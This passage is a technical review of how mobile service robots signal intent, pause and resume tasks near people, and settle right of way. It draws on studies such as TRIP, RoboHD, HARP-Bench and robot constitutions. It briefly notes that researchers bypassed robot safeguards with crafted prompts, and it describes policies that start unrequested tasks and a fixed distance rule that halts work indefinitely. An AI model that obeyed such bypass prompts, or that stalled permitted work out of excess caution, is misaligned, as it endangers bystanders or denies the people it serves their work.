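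The task distracted people. They rated the mental demand at 8.6 out of 21, compared with 4.1 without it, and walked at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11. They no longer rated any controller reliably better than another, but their movements still differed. They settled encounters 2.35 seconds before closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 with the plain one. They also walked more smoothly with Social Momentum than with the plain controller, while the adaptive-side controller's advantage over the plain one was too small to be reliable.

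The researchers expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did. It seems to help both by similar amounts. Among distracted people, Social Momentum seemed to help faster walkers more, but the overall test for an effect of speed was not significant.

These walkers were less distracted than the phone users in Seoul. They had done a practice round, heard a gong when it was time to set off, and met the robot on every crossing. The study shows that people can respond to a robot's motion while partly distracted, but not how they respond to a robot they haven't noticed.

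Both groups came from around a university, with average ages of 22 and 24. People in the first group described themselves as fairly familiar with robots. Each person met one robot at a time, moving at its manufacturer's recommended limit of 0.33 m/s. If the bin robot drives at 1.0 m/s towards someone walking at 1.2 m/s, they close a gap of 3.6 metres in 1.63 seconds, so the robot would have to show its passing side from much further away to give the same notice. Goyal and colleagues plan to test a faster robot and try the system among crowds in their own building.

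### Lights, gaze, sound and speech

People can misread a turn signal on a robot, even though most adults know turn signals from cars. In *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018) fitted yellow lights to a robot that drove at 0.75 m/s down a corridor 1.85 metres wide. In a pilot with 13 people, some thought the blinking light showed where the robot would go, and others thought it told them where to go. According to slides by Hart, one of the team, the group split in half. People who read the signal differently move to opposite sides, so a misunderstood signal can be worse than no signal.

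The main trial made conflicts as likely as possible. The robot started blinking its light 7 metres from the person but turned only at 2.75 metres, always towards the side that people tended to choose themselves. All ten people in the group without the light got in its way, as did nine of the ten in the group with it. Another group first saw the robot change lanes at the far end of the corridor with its light blinking, and only two of those ten then got in its way. Seeing the lane change without the light helped much less, and there were still seven conflicts.

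One silent demonstration was therefore enough to teach the signal. Porters who pass the bin robot every day would soon learn it, but a visitor who first meets the robot at a blind corner would not have had the chance to learn it.

People may need less teaching to understand a turn of the head. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, first tested how much walkers rely on this cue. Two of the researchers walked towards strangers in a busy university hallway. They bumped, brushed or had to dodge in 49% of encounters when they looked the opposite way from where they were about to go, compared with 30% when they looked where they were going.

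The team then mounted a screen on the robot showing a head that turned towards the lane it was about to take. Eight of the 16 people who saw the head got in the robot's way, as did all 11 who saw a turn signal instead. The samples are small, and the team discarded data from 11 other participants, most of them because the software had failed. The robot also signalled only 4 metres from the person, because its sensors detected people less reliably than in the earlier trial. Still, half of those who saw the head understood it on first sight, with less warning than Fernandez's group had.

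Where a robot looks seems to matter more than whether it has a face. Hart and colleagues cite a video study by Khambhaita and colleagues in which viewers could better tell which way a robot would turn at a junction when its head pointed along its planned path. They also cite a virtual-reality study by Lynch and colleagues in which eye contact from simulated walkers didn't help people crossing their path work out who was going where. Giving the bin robot a friendly face whose eyes follow each passer-by would probably do little to help navigation.

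Projecting the robot's route onto the floor leaves people less to interpret. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) cites an experiment by Watanabe and colleagues in which walkers who saw a robot's projected path kept going and moved towards the wall earlier. An arrow on the floor shows the robot's own route, so people are less likely to take it as an instruction to them. Someone looking down at a phone might also see it, though bright light or a crowd could hide it.

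Sound reaches people who aren't looking. *Familiar Acoustic Cues for Legible Service Robots* cites earlier work suggesting that sounds work better than words across cultures and languages. But a beep signals only that something is there. It suits blind corners, where people first need to notice the robot. It has to come early enough for them to look up and see which way the robot is moving. On a ward, a robot that beeped at everyone would soon become a nuisance.

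Speech can be more exact, and it is the natural choice when the robot needs something specific, such as someone to free a wheel or take a bin. It works less well when a person and the robot are passing each other. Fernandez and colleagues note that people can be too far away to hear a robot's voice or read its screen. The person also has to wait for the robot to finish speaking. If the robot takes two seconds to say that it will keep left, a gap closing at 2.2 m/s shrinks by 4.4 metres.

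Combining signals helps only if they match. Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, argue from research on human communication that matching cues strengthen one another, while contradictory ones cause confusion. If the bin robot blinks left while still rolling straight ahead, the person has to decide which signal to believe. The robot should start drifting left, even slightly, as soon as the light comes on.

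### Why a stop is hard to read

Urakami and Seaborn also note that people interpret what a robot fails to do. A robot that stops without explanation still gives an impression, but its designers have little control over what that impression is.

The impression is so uncertain because several explanations fit the same stop. Suppose a person sees the bin robot standing in front of a doorway and thinks there is a 40% chance that it is giving way, a 30% chance that it is stuck and a 30% chance that it has paused for some other reason. All three would produce a stationary robot, so by Bayes' rule the stop doesn't change those chances. The four travellers at the airport faced the same uncertainty when the cleaning robot halted in front of them.

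Suppose the robot backs up a little, and that robots do this half the time when they are giving way but only 5% of the time otherwise. The person's belief that it is giving way then rises from 40% to 87%. This fits the finding by Reinhardt and colleagues that viewers understood a backward movement best. *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (Hetherington, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed 102 people videos of a robot yielding at a doorway, and they found retreating the most socially acceptable cue. Reinhardt and Bengler later had 50 people in virtual reality adjust the backward movement, setting the shortest distance that made the message clear and the speed they preferred.

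An abrupt stop is even harder to interpret. When the bin robot brakes hard from 1.0 m/s, it stops in 0.4 seconds, and the person has almost no time to see what it is doing. If it slows at a tenth of that rate, it takes 4 seconds and 2 metres to stop, so the person can see it giving way. In a head-on meeting, the robot must also move aside.

*But where are you going* warns that when a robot's safety system triggers, the emergency stop usually overrides any considerate movement already under way. If this happens halfway through a drift to the left, the robot ends up standing at an angle across the corridor, perhaps with its left light still blinking. The planner should therefore start the movement early enough to keep the robot outside the distance at which the safety system triggers. Designers should also connect the safety system to the robot's signals, so that an emergency stop cancels the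 turn light and shows something different from giving way. Digit 5's drop to its knees is hard to mistake for a brief pause, but a trial would have to test whether strangers take it as an invitation to walk past.

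## Pausing a task and taking it up again

When a person approaches, the robot has to judge whether they affect its task, bring its current movement to a state it can safely hold, and then wait or move away. Before it resumes the task, it has to check what has changed. The person may have left, taken the bin the robot was about to lift, or started working beside the shelf.

The safety layer stops the robot at the separation distance at any stage of the pause-and-resume cycle. The planner and the task layer handle the rest of the cycle. The better they do this, the less often the robot needs a safety stop and the less time it stands still afterwards.

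### Judging whether the person matters

Distance is the simplest test, but it doesn't distinguish a porter coming for a bin from a visitor walking past. Arreghini, Abbate and colleagues (2024), in *A Service Robot in the Wild*, compared distance with a prediction of who wanted to interact. They put a small robot holding a box of chocolates on a table at a university campus in Lugano and tracked 1,777 people over about five hours. Every five minutes, the robot switched between three behaviours. In one, it held the box out and never moved. In another, it turned and offered the box to anyone within 1.5 metres. In the third, a neural network used each person's movements, face and gaze to estimate how likely they were to interact, and the robot offered the box when the estimate passed 85%.

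People reached for the box after 44.9% of the 254 offers based on the prediction and 35.9% of the 184 based on distance, a difference that could just about be chance. The share of passers-by who reached for a chocolate was nearly the same, at 18.4% with the prediction and 19.3% with the distance rule. The prediction seems to have targeted the offers better without getting more people to reach for a chocolate. Fewer mistaken offers would still help a robot with work to do, because it pauses needlessly for each one.

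Once the robot had made an offer, it withdrew the offer only when the estimate fell below 75%. Arreghini and colleagues used two thresholds because such estimates jitter. Suppose four readings in a row are 86%, 84%, 87% and 83%. With a single threshold at 85%, the robot would extend its arm, pull it back, then do both again, although the person had done nothing different. With the lower threshold for stopping, it extends its arm once and keeps it there. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. The drawback is that the robot reacts more slowly when someone does lose interest, so the gap between the thresholds should be only wide enough to absorb the jitter.

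The bin robot could use such an estimate to decide whether to hold still within a porter's reach or drive on. It shouldn't move closer to someone just because the estimate is low. The robot in Lugano stayed on its table, so a wrong guess did no harm. It also couldn't tell from its estimate whether someone wanted a bin or wanted to press the stop button.

### Finding a safe point to stop

Stopping is usually harmless for a robot that is only driving, but for one handling a load it can be worse than continuing. If an arm halts with a bin half on a shelf, the bin may slide off onto the approaching person, while finishing the movement might take only another second.

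*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives each of a household robot's skills a label that specifies when the robot may interrupt it.

| Skill | When the robot may stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to another table | At any time | The team judged it harmless |
| Putting a block in a basket | At any time | Nothing is left in a hazardous state |
| Stacking cubes | After releasing each cube | The stack is stable between cubes |
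| Putting a block in a drawer | After opening, placing or closing | Each stage ends in a stable state |
| Putting a ball in a hand-held can | Only at the end | Letting go drops the ball or the can |
| Hanging a roll of tape | Only at the end | The arm is holding the roll in line with the peg |

In 125 trials, a Unitree G1 humanoid received a new instruction partway through a job. It always stopped at the right moment when it used labels that specified when each skill could be interrupted. The best of three planning methods that ignored the labels did so 51.6% of the time. The researchers wrote the labels by hand and the program only applied them, so the perfect score doesn't show that a robot could work out the labels itself. The labels also don't cover where the robot stops, so a robot that may stop walking at any time still needs the map of places where it must not wait, such as doorways.

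The person's distance determines whether the robot has time to finish. Suppose the bin robot is parked and its arm needs 1.5 seconds to lower a bin onto a shelf at 0.25 m/s. If the arm reacts and brakes as the wheels do, it needs 0.56 metres of separation at that speed. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the arm can finish if the person is at least 3 metres away when the robot detects them. If they are only 2 metres away, the arm has 0.9 seconds and should draw the bin back over the robot's own deck. If there isn't time for that, the safety layer will halt the arm regardless of the label, and the gripper must keep holding the bin.

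A sudden change of command can make a robot drop what it is holding. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a human operator took over a robot hand while it was holding a drill or a bread clip. Switching directly to the operator's commands made the commanded finger positions jump, and the hand often dropped the tool or released the drill's trigger. A method that started from the fingers' current position and added only the operator's changes kept the grip in nearly all of its 30 trials on each task. A pause should avoid the same jump by keeping the last grip command while the arm comes to a stop.

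The 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, includes a "normal stop" for everyday use. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, this stop should not release the load unintentionally, and it should give workers less reason to misuse the emergency stop. A humanoid also has to stay upright when it stops. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a method that predicts whether a safe stop is still possible and, if it isn't, damps the robot's movements.

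### Interrupting a policy from outside

Engineers can't rely on a trained policy to pause when told to. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, trace this to the training data. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still, so the policy gets no examples of waiting. When the researchers gave six policies an empty instruction in simulation, all six started moving in every episode, and five often completed a task nobody had requested. Adding "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. Further training on examples of holding still prevented unrequested tasks, but it kept the arm reliably in place in only one of three training runs.

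These experiments tested only whether a policy starts, but the missing examples would probably also affect whether it can pause halfway. It is more dependable to leave the policy alone and stop passing its commands to the motors. The program that does this must send suitable commands instead. One safeguard that Jang and colleagues tested held the arm still with the gripper open, which is fine before a task starts but would make the robot drop a bin it was carrying partway through.

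In November 2026, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, presented a system called TRIP that interrupts a policy in this way. Normally, a language-model agent starts a policy and can't reconsider until that run ends. Consulting the agent more often would shorten this blind period, but each decision takes seconds. Noticing that someone has come close is a much simpler job, which a small vision model can do in a fraction of a second. TRIP therefore works as follows:

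1. The agent chooses an action, such as running the policy, moving the base or waiting. With it, the agent writes a short Python program called a *tripwire*.
2. While the action runs, the tripwire checks the scene. It can ask the small model where a person is, read their distance from a depth image, and compare this with earlier checks in its memory.
3. If the tripwire finds no reason to interrupt, the action continues.
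4. If it finds one, such as a person 0.6 metres away and getting closer, TRIP halts the action and holds the robot still.
5. TRIP then wakes the agent and gives it the reason and the tripwire's memory. The agent chooses the next action and keeps or rewrites the tripwire.

TRIP also halts the robot if the tripwire crashes or takes too long.

On a real robot arm, a check took 0.24 seconds on average and an agent decision took 4.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.4 metres during a check and 6.9 metres during a decision. If the robot kept moving while the agent decided, the person could reach it and walk past before the decision was made. In TRIP, the arm is already stationary while the agent decides, but the delay still matters to anyone the robot is blocking, because they must wait more than four seconds before it begins to back out.

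A check can also miss someone for longer than 0.24 seconds. The example tripwire that Chen and colleagues give the agent checks for people every 0.8 seconds, and in that time a person walks 1.3 metres. It interrupts if someone is within 0.6 metres, or is within 1.5 metres and approaching. A person 1.6 metres away at one check could therefore be 0.3 metres away at the next. The robot still needs the safety layer's stop, although a tripwire can make that stop rarer.

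### How much TRIP helps

To test TRIP, Chen and colleagues built RoboHD, a set of 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person disturbs a wheeled robot with an arm. The person may mop the floor on the robot's route, slide away a plate it needs, close the fridge it has opened, or chop vegetables beside it. If the robot touches the person, it fails the scene. The main comparison was with a *turn-based* agent that used the same language model and the same tools for moving and looking, but chose in advance how long each run of the policy would last. With the strongest of the four policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the 168 scenes ended as follows:

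| Controller | Finished without contact | Touched the person | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35 | 86 | 47 |
| Turn-based agent | 52 | 66 | 50 |
| TRIP | 65 | 32 | 71 |

TRIP had 34 fewer contacts than the turn-based agent but finished only 13 more tasks. In the other 21 scenes, the robot harmed nobody but didn't finish. In 41 of TRIP's 71 unfinished scenes, the agent gave up and reported that it was stuck. TRIP helped most when the person blocked the route, finishing 50% of the tasks compared with the turn-based agent's 33%. Both agents finished 38% when the person just worked nearby and about 73% when nobody was in the kitchen, so the tripwires hardly reduced task completion when the robot was alone.

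The real trials used an arm fixed beside a table, which had to hang up a mug or a towel. One of the researchers either blocked the arm or took the object away and put it back later. With this interference, TRIP succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, compared with 5 for the turn-based agent and 1 for the policy alone. Without it, TRIP succeeded in 13 of 20, so the disturbances hardly lowered its success rate. In one trial, a tripwire stopped the arm when a hand reached towards it, and the agent resumed the policy once no hand had been visible for two seconds. The researcher knew the system and followed one of two simple scripts, so a stranger would be harder for the robot to handle.

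### Why a fixed distance rule waits too long

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs to keep rewriting the tripwire. They measured safety as the share of scenes without contact. They included only the 150 scenes that at least one controller could finish with nobody else in the kitchen, so that a robot would not score as safe just because it never got far.

| Rule for interrupting the policy | Safety | Task success |
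|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites the tripwire as the scene changes | 81.3% | 38.7% |
| The agent writes one tripwire and keeps it | 61.3% | 33.3% |
| The robot holds still while a person is within 0.6 m | 86.0% | 16.1% |

The fixed distance rule avoided contact in seven more scenes than the rewritten tripwires but finished 38 fewer tasks. It held the robot still and didn't wake the agent until the person had stayed more than 0.7 metres away for a full second, so the robot couldn't back away, take another route or do a different part of the job. In 113 of the 168 scenes, the person's position was within 0.9 metres of a place where the robot's base needed to go, and the median distance was 0.61 metres. Under the fixed rule, a person who stayed where they were working could hold up the robot indefinitely.

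The example tripwire avoids this by interrupting at 0.6 metres while a person is moving, but only at 0.3 metres once they have stood still for five seconds. After an interruption, it interrupts again only if the person comes another 0.15 metres closer. If a porter walked up and began restocking a shelf, the robot would stop, the agent would see that the porter was busy, and the robot could then carry on beside them.

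Two features of the benchmark affect the size of this gap. First, when the simulated person blocks the route, they step away only once the robot comes within 0.5 metres. A robot that always halts at 0.6 metres may never get close enough to make them move, whereas a real cleaner would finish mopping and move on. Chen and colleagues give only overall scores for the fixed rule, so we don't know how much this affected its result. Second, RoboHD penalises contact but not closeness. The separation formula would keep the bin robot stationary at 0.4 metres, so the robot couldn't use a 0.3-metre margin while driving. An agent that can move the robot elsewhere would still have an advantage over a rule that can only hold it still.

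When the agent wrote its tripwire once and never changed it, it was no safer than the turn-based agent, which had no tripwire. One explanation is that a tripwire that suits the approach to the fridge can be useless while the robot is putting down a plate. A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent fits this explanation. It wrote about half as many tripwires per scene as the usual agent, GPT-6.1-sol, and touched the person in 17 of 40 scenes, compared with 9 for GPT-6.1-sol. But the two models differ in other ways, so the number of tripwires may not be the cause.

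### Checking what has changed

While the robot waits, the person may change the task. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, November 2026) divides what people do near a robot arm into four kinds of activity. In *cueing*, the person's behaviour shows what the robot should do, as when someone carrying a plate approaches a closed microwave. In *contribution*, the person does part of the job. In *interruption*, they temporarily take or occupy something the robot needs. In *co-presence*, they do unrelated work nearby, which changes only the space where the robot can move safely.

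The benchmark has 37 simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested four trained policies and two hand-written planners that received the exact position of every object. One planner also received the person's pose and activity. The table shows both planners and the two most informative policies: π₀, a vision-language-action model, and ACT, a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

| Controller | Cueing | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence | All tasks | Collisions |
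|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with information about the person | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| Planner without it | 38% | 54% | 0% | 97% | 48% | 30% |
| π₀ | 16% | 16% | 9% | 31% | 19% | 21% |
| ACT | 11% | 4% | 9% | 18% | 10% | 10% |

The planner without information about the person did almost perfectly when the person was only working nearby, but failed almost every time the person interrupted. Having the objects' locations didn't help it when someone was holding one. So before the bin robot resumes, it must check that its path is clear, that the bin is still there, that nobody is holding it, and that nobody has already delivered it.

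Failed manipulation, including failure to recover after the person had changed something, accounted for 60% to 66% of the trained policies' failures, and collisions accounted for 22% to 27%. ACT collided half as often as π₀ but also finished about half as many tasks. A policy that makes less progress may have fewer chances to hit anyone.

Training on demonstrations with people helped a little. Zhou and colleagues trained ACT separately on each of 25 tasks, using 300 demonstrations per task, either with or without people. Including people raised its average success rate around people from 10% to 15% and left its success rate without people about the same. Success rose most for contribution, from 10% to 18%, and least for interruption, from 5% to 8%.

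In tests on a real arm that put objects in a bin, a policy trained without people succeeded in 40% of 30 trials when it worked alone. When a person did part of the job, it succeeded in 13%, compared with 33% for a policy trained on simulated contributions. When a person picked up or occupied an object the robot needed, the policy trained without people and one trained on simulated interruptions each succeeded in 0 of 30 trials. About 12 successes would have been likely if interruptions had done no harm.

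TRIP succeeded 25 times out of 40, which suggests that pausing a policy from outside may be easier than training it to pause. The two experiments don't test this directly, because TRIP's policies learned from real demonstrations of different tasks, and TRIP used a large language model to interpret each interruption.

Policies can also hesitate too much around people. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies near simulated hands holding objects. On the hardest of these tasks, the best policy succeeded in 51% of trials and collided in 10%, so nearly four in ten failed without a collision. Across the benchmark, such failures included arms that halted too cautiously, swung back and forth until time ran out, or reached for the wrong object.

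### What simulated people leave out

The simulated people in RoboHD and HARP-Bench follow scripts. The robot's progress triggers some of their actions, for example when its gripper nears an object, but they don't interpret its behaviour. A real person who sees a robot stop may walk on, stop too, or step round it, depending on what they think the stop means. Neither benchmark can reproduce a misunderstanding like the one at the airport, or show whether a pause would seem polite or irritating. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't directly measure whether the robot waited appropriately, chose a sensible detour or made people uncomfortable.

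RoboHD also pauses the simulation while the agent decides what to do, so the simulated person never has to wait. Its tripwires triggered the agent about ten times per minute of robot time. At 4.3 seconds per decision, a real robot would stand still for about 44 extra seconds for every minute of work. During these delays, people in a corridor would walk past, queue behind the robot or give up on it, and the agent's analysis of the scene would go out of date.

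### Resuming

A robot that resumes as soon as the person crosses a line may stop again a moment later. The fixed rule in RoboHD guards against this with the same kind of double threshold as the chocolate robot. A short delay helps too, because someone who has stepped back to pick up a second bin will return within a few seconds. The robot should also predict where people will be once it is moving, so it doesn't drive into their new path as the airport robot did. Starting slowly, with a light or a small movement in the intended direction, gives anyone still nearby time to react.

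When a robot resumes a task, its policy should respond to the current scene rather than replay the rest of its old movement. The robot in *CIRRA* puts a paused skill on standby and restarts it from what the cameras currently show, so it can adjust if a block has moved. It also keeps its list of unfinished jobs fixed and inserts any new request at a suitable point. Zhang and colleagues compared this with methods that have a language model write a new plan after each request. In a text-only test with 120 episodes, one of those methods dropped or reordered unfinished steps in 84. If a porter asks the bin robot for a small favour, the robot should still complete its remaining deliveries.

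The robot also needs to know which steps it has actually completed. It may have sent a command to put down a bin just before the pause, without the bin ever reaching the shelf. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records its goal, finished steps and pending work, and checks results against what it observes. In 164 simulated service cases, the agent succeeded in 84.8% with one vision-language model and 91.5% with another, 9.8 and 18.9 percentage points better than the comparison agent. On a real humanoid, it passed 92% of tests of single abilities but only 63.3% of complete tasks, so keeping good records doesn't make up for errors that accumulate over a long job.

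Whether a robot may resume a task by itself depends on who paused it. If the robot stopped to let someone pass, it can resume by itself once the way is clear. If a person stopped it to talk, it should find out what they want. *ExpressMM* (2026) describes an earlier service robot, CoBot, that let people ask what it was doing, cancel the task, insert a new one immediately or schedule one for later. If someone pressed the stop button, only a person may release the robot, even if the corridor is clear.

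## Which norms a robot should follow near people

A robot must stop when someone presses its stop button, but most people who come near it give no such order. It therefore needs norms for who goes first, whose instructions to follow and how much it may ask of strangers.

### Eight principles and where they conflict

Francis and colleagues break good behaviour around people into eight principles.

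| Principle | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Safety | Avoid harming people, other robots and the surroundings |
| Comfort | Avoid annoying or stressing people |
| Legibility | Let people tell what it is about to do |
| Politeness | Show consideration in how it moves and what it says |
| Social competency | Follow local conventions, such as which side to pass on |
| Understanding other agents | Predict and accommodate what others are doing |
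| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or break a deadlock |
| Contextual appropriateness | Weigh the other principles to suit the place, the task and the people |

Earlier, the robot chose the path *τ* that minimised its own cost *c* plus a single social cost. With these principles, it minimises

*c*(*τ*) + *w*₁*s*₁(*τ*) + … + *w*₇*s*₇(*τ*)

Each *s* measures how badly the path does on one principle, and the context sets the weights *w*.

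The weights matter because the principles often conflict. To be polite, a robot should wait at a lift door for someone else to enter, but if they wait too, it has to be proactive and go in or tell them to go ahead. The local convention may be to keep right, but the person ahead may have already drifted to that side. Restaurant staff call "corner" before they come round one, and a robot could do the same, but on a hospital ward at night this would wake patients.

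Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot taking an emergency drug to a doctor, where completing the task matters more than politeness. Suppose the bin robot can either wait 8 seconds at a junction or cut in front of someone, which carries a penalty of 4 points for impoliteness. If it is carrying post and each second of delay adds a penalty of 0.1 points, waiting adds 0.8 points, so the robot should wait. If it is carrying the drug and each second adds 2 points, waiting adds 16 points, so it should go first.

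If safety were only one more weighted term, the same calculation would justify a collision whenever the task was urgent enough. The separation distance must therefore remain a fixed limit, whatever the robot is carrying. Within that limit, the framework does not specify who should set the weights or how.

### Which principle viewers noticed most

In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues tested three of these principles against each other. They recruited 200 people online and kept the 166 who passed an attention check. Each watched four videos of Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, coming round a blind corner into a hallway 1.5 metres wide and passing someone walking towards it.

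In one video, the robot kept to the right, walked at 0.5 m/s and pointed its arm where it was about to go. In each of the other videos, it dropped one of these behaviours by walking down the middle, speeding up to 1.3 m/s or not pointing. Viewers ranked the robot with all three behaviours best and the one in the middle worst, with no reliable difference between the fast robot and the one that didn't point. They rated the slow robot in the middle as seeming less safe than the fast one on the right.

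Ikeda and colleagues conclude that designers should give social norms particular importance. But a robot in the middle of such a narrow hallway both breaks a convention and leaves people little room, so either could explain their result. A video of the robot keeping to the left would have separated the two, because keeping left breaks the convention but leaves as much room as keeping right. In the Michigan hallway study, clearly signalling an unusual side worked better than giving no signal, which suggests that the convention matters less.

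The ranking also depends on how strongly the robot broke the principle in each video, so a robot moving at 3 m/s might have come last. The study is good evidence that a robot should keep to one side, but it only weakly supports the general claim that norms matter more than safe speed.

### Who should go first

The simplest norm is that people always go first. Serve Robotics says it designed its delivery robots to give pedestrians right of way. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. The case for this norm is that a collision may badly hurt a person, and waiting does the robot no harm. Passers-by also never agreed to make room for the robot.

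A robot that holds still whenever people are near may delay someone else who is waiting for what it carries. It may also never finish its task, as the kitchen simulations showed with the fixed distance rule. People often wait too, as many walkers did in the crossing experiment by Vassallo and colleagues.

Cooperative planners, such as the one by Trautman and colleagues, in effect rely on the robot and the person to share the effort of avoiding each other. People do this with each other, and it helps the robot avoid freezing in a crowd. But it is unfair to anyone who can't easily move aside.

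Under a more flexible norm, whichever side would lose more by waiting goes first. The robot itself loses nothing, so its side counts the loss to the people it serves. In a trial of the planner in *SHINE* (2024), a robot met two people crossing its path. It let the fast walker go first and passed ahead of the slow one without disturbing that person's path. Speed is only a rough guide to how much someone would lose by waiting, since a person may be walking slowly because each step hurts.

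*Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments* (2026) tested a similar idea with two robots in a space 4 metres square. The robots succeeded in all 300 trials when priority depended on what each was carrying and doing, but in only a third of trials when the order of priority was fixed. In a narrow aisle, the fixed order prevented conflicts, but the robots ran out of time. Robots can tell each other what they are carrying, but a robot has to guess why a person is hurrying.

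### Rules written by the maker

Robot makers can also write the norms down as rules in ordinary language and put them in the prompt of the model that chooses the robot's actions. Google DeepMind calls such a set of rules a *robot constitution*.

Google DeepMind's first set of rules for robots, in *AutoRT* (2024), adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The rules prohibited injuring people but left out Asimov's ban on letting them come to harm through inaction. They put protecting the robot above obeying people, in case someone asked for a task that would damage it. They also banned tasks involving people or animals. The team tested the rules in scenes containing people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. The share of the model's proposed tasks that were safe and feasible rose from 18% without the rules to 83% when the rules guided both the proposals and a second check.

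That left 5 unsuitable tasks out of 30, and *AutoRT* warns that putting rules in a prompt doesn't guarantee they'll be followed. The robots therefore also had physical emergency stops and human supervisors. A ban on tasks involving people also doesn't help when someone approaches, because the robot has usually chosen its task before the person arrives.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use models to generate constitutions, or sets of rules, for robots. A model described how an ordinary scene could become dangerous and wrote rules to prevent it. Another program searched for situations where a rule would fail and amended the rule. On ASIMOV, a benchmark for judging whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation, these amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from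 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%.

One generated rule requires the robot to move "slowly and predictably" near people, which suits a corridor. Another requires consent before any action, so the bin robot would have to ask every passer-by for permission. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for all robots. They point out that a factory may want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to keep working. Someone therefore has to choose between those norms before writing the rule.

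Rules help only if the robot recognises when they apply. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which includes videos of accidents about to happen. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds in judging the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, long enough for a person to walk 1.2 metres. Every model tested also broke stated physical limits, such as a maximum payload, in more than 30% of cases.

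Those were models from September 2025. The next version, ASIMOV-Agentic (July 2026), tests how a model supervises a robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. *ARC* (2026) objects that passing such a test doesn't establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. Passing also doesn't replace a certified stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

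### Three difficult cases

The four norms give different results when the robot is carrying urgent medicine, is halfway through lowering a heavy load, or is standing on an access ramp.

| Norm | Urgent medicine | Half-lowered load | Access ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always go first | The robot waits, and so does the patient | The robot halts with the load in the air | The robot leaves, unless its designers equated yielding with stopping |
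| Both share the effort | Works if the person can step aside | The person must do all the avoiding for a moment | Asks a wheelchair user for something they can't do |
| Priority follows the cost of waiting | The robot goes first, with a warning | The robot finishes if there is time | The robot leaves at once |
| The maker's written rules | Depends on whether they cover urgency | Depends on whether they cover safe stopping points | Works if they ban waiting on ramps |

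Suppose the medicine robot meets 12 people and loses 5 seconds to each. The minute's delay hardly matters for a routine prescription, but it could matter a lot in an emergency. Even then, the robot shouldn't hold up a patient on the way to surgery, who may be in just as much danger. A delivery company gains if its robots always go first, so it might label every delivery urgent. The hospital's staff should therefore decide which loads are urgent and keep a record of their decisions.

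A robot handling a heavy load needs priority only until the load is secure, which delays a person who is far enough away by a second or two.

The robot should not stay on the ramp. The Pittsburgh incident showed that a robot can block someone's way out of the road just by standing still, so "people go first" has to mean that the robot gives up space. A written ban on staying there works well because it doesn't depend on the robot recognising a wheelchair in time.

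Comparing the consequences of waiting gives the most sensible result in all three cases, but the robot often lacks the information to do it. A reasonable compromise is to let people go first by default, with exceptions for loads that staff have marked urgent and movements that are dangerous to interrupt, and to ban waiting in places such as ramps. No experiment has yet compared this combination with the simpler norms.

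### Giving way is different from obeying

A robot can let a stranger pass without taking orders from them, because making space for someone doesn't require giving them control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises that users can redirect the robot without technical language. This is convenient for a porter, but it could also let a visitor redirect the robot.

The following division of authority would suit the bin robot. Here, a co-worker is someone who works alongside the robot, such as a porter or nurse, and an operator is someone responsible for running it.

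| Action | Bystander | Co-worker | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask it to clear the way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take a bin from it | No | If the bin is for their ward | Yes |
| Change its task or destination | No | Within limits the operator sets | Yes |
| Release it after an emergency stop | No | If trained to | Yes |
| Make it ignore the separation distance | No | No | No |

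Anyone should be able to stop the robot because anyone may notice a danger that its sensors have missed. A visitor who sees a child behind the robot doesn't need to know its task to see that it should stop. Needless stops usually do little harm compared with an injury. If 99 out of 100 stops are needless and each takes a minute, the hospital loses 99 minutes of robot time for the one stop that prevents an injury.

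Redirecting the robot starts a new movement towards a place the speaker has chosen. A stranger could use this to steal the load or send the robot into someone's way. Sermanet and colleagues note that researchers have used carefully worded prompts to bypass the safeguards of commercial robots controlled by language models.

If bystanders have a right to stop the robot, the rules should also limit what "stop" means. Stopping must not make the robot drop its load. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine, the stop should alert an operator, who can check the scene and quickly let the robot continue. A bystander on a ramp needs the robot to move, so when asked to clear the way, it should take a short, safe route off the ramp and wait there.

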